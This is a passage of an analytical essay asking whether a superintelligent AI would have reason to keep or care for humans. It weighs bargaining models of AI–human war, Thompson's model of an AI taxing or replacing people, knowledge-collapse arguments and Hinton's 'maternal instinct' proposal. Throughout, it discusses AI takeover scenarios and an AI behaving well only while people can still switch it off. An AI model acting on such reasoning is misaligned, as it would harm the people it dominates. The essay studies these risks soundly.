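Salib and Goldstein argue that war would also be wasteful for the AI. Suppose that a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40 percent of the total to each side, so both would do better with any agreed split that gives each more than that.

The same arithmetic leaves humans with less as the AI gets stronger. If the AI would win 99 times out of 100 and the war would destroy only 1 percent of resources, it could expect to get about 98 percent of the total by fighting, so humans could bargain for at most 2 percent. That might be plenty in a very rich world, but it keeps shrinking as the AI becomes more certain of an easy win. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it lost its reasons to cooperate. They write that "we are dead either way" if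 the first AI that people consider for rights is already that powerful.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic. In the relevant version of Thompson's model, the AI cares nothing for people, no government can punish it, and nobody can escape. It can take everything at once, or it can take a regular tax that leaves people with a reason to keep producing. It prefers the tax if

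δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gets by taking everything now, s is what it can take in each later year from people who have stopped producing much, T is the yearly tax, and δ is how much next year's income counts compared with this year's. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 10, δ has to be at least 40 ÷ 90, or 0.44. Thompson expects a system with no natural lifespan to be very patient, so it should meet this condition easily.

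The weak point is T, which assumes that human work stays valuable. If the AI could clear the same land and run machines there that bring in 70 a year, it would do better without the people. A more patient AI would be more willing to accept the initial expense of replacing them. Even if Thompson's conclusion holds, this is hardly the care people hope for, since Thompson concedes that the AI might become a slave-owner that keeps people fit so that they produce more.

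### How long people could stay useful

Two recent economic models describe what people might still add to AI's work. In one market in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI that matches average human competence lowers wages but leaves all fourteen workers employed. In another, where AI is better at coordinating work, some human coordinators lose their jobs but the specialists keep theirs. The specialists' wages must be low enough to compete with the price of computing and high enough to make the job worth taking.

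In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people check AI's work because uncaught mistakes can create legal and financial liabilities. As AI improves, checking requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify. The paper calls the human advantage "strictly provisional". Its theoretical results explain how people could remain useful, but not for how long.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this period has already ended in some fields. In chess, a human and an AI working together play better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone. They add that doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. Neither example covers whole jobs, but both count against the view that a human checker always improves the result.

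Checking AI's work could keep humans useful, perhaps for a long time, as lighter tasks did for the old people in Simmons's survey. But this would only postpone the question of how an AI would treat people who can't help it at all.

### Grandmothers as keepers of knowledge

Humans might be worth keeping for what they know, even if AI did everything else better, just as an old woman can be valuable to her people because she remembers how they survived the last drought.

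*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a reason to think that human knowledge will stay important. In the paper's model, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of a person's own situation. People who work out their own problems also add a little to general knowledge. When AI gives them good personal advice, they make less effort and general knowledge shrinks. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

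In *Your LLM needs a grandmother* (2026), Robbins replied that the model leaves out older experts. Robbins uses Hawkes's work to argue that grandmothers work for their dependants rather than for any private return. Senior doctors, lawyers and engineers could similarly check AI's output and pass on what they know, and they wouldn't stop just because AI had made learning less rewarding.

Even a few older experts might matter. Suppose that shared knowledge loses a tenth of its value every year and that the young have stopped adding to it. Without new contributions, it shrinks towards zero. If older experts add 2 units a year, it settles at 20 units, where the yearly loss equals what they add.

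But today's experts were once young learners. If the young stop learning because AI gives them the answers, no new experts will replace the old ones in 30 years. Robbins's grandmothers would delay the collapse but couldn't prevent it unless someone kept training their successors.

Robbins also gives society a reason to value old experts, but this doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to value humans. An AI would need humans only for knowledge it couldn't get itself. As Robbins notes, Acemoglu and colleagues show that knowledge doesn't collapse if some of it comes from a source that doesn't depend on human learning. An AI that does its own research could be that source.

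### Training an AI to care

Natural selection could favour care for parents only if it helped the carers leave more descendants or came with another trait that did. But developers can try to train an AI to care about people whether or not people are useful to it. If they succeed, the argument about usefulness loses most of its importance.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would produce the right kind of care. Natural selection favored reproduction, but people came to want things that used to accompany it. Similarly, an AI trained to love its creators might keep people alive against their will or stop them from having children. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent good. Its concern for people would be mixed with its other preferences, so it might want to alter the people it preserved,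 just as a human nature lover might want to rid nature of its cruellest parasites.

This worry isn't far-fetched, since some of the peoples Simmons described regarded killing an old parent as proof of devotion. But an imprecise process can also produce more care than it was meant to. A daughter may go on feeding a mother who can no longer help her because what people want is only loosely connected to what selection rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that care can miss its target in many ways, but they haven't shown how likely a disastrous miss is.

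Care that training produces in one setting may not carry over to another, so good behaviour in current systems doesn't settle whether an AI would have a reason to care for weaker humans. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some people already find AI systems well aligned, but they think behaviour in training is little evidence of what an AI would do once it was much smarter and had far more options.

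The most important situation is also the hardest to test, because the AI doesn't need people and people can't switch it off. A son's kindness to a mother who still minds his children is weak evidence of how he will treat her once she is bedridden. Similarly, good behaviour from an AI that still depends on people is weak evidence of how it will treat them once it no longer does.

### Hinton's mother and baby

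Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, reverses the family roles, with AI as the mother and humans as the baby. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reports a talk in which Hinton said that we know of only one case where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one: "a mother being controlled by her baby". Hinton wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. He thinks most such AIs would keep it even if they could remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die.

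The comparison with a mother and baby suits humans better than the one with ageing parents, because a baby doesn't have to be useful. But selection favoured mothers who cared for their babies because a baby carries half its mother's genes and has its whole reproductive life ahead of it, and humans offer an AI nothing equivalent. Developers would have to create the maternal instinct through training, so Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about an AI that loves its parents apply here too. They also mostly don't expect humanlike drives to survive once an AI starts to reflect on and change itself, whereas Hinton relies on the AI wanting to keep them.

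Maternal care has limits as well, since mothers in many societies have killed newborns they couldn't raise. A baby controls its mother only in that she responds when it cries. She decides where it lives, what it eats and when it sleeps, and this is acceptable largely because the baby will grow up and make its own decisions. Humans who relied on an AI mother might never get to make theirs.
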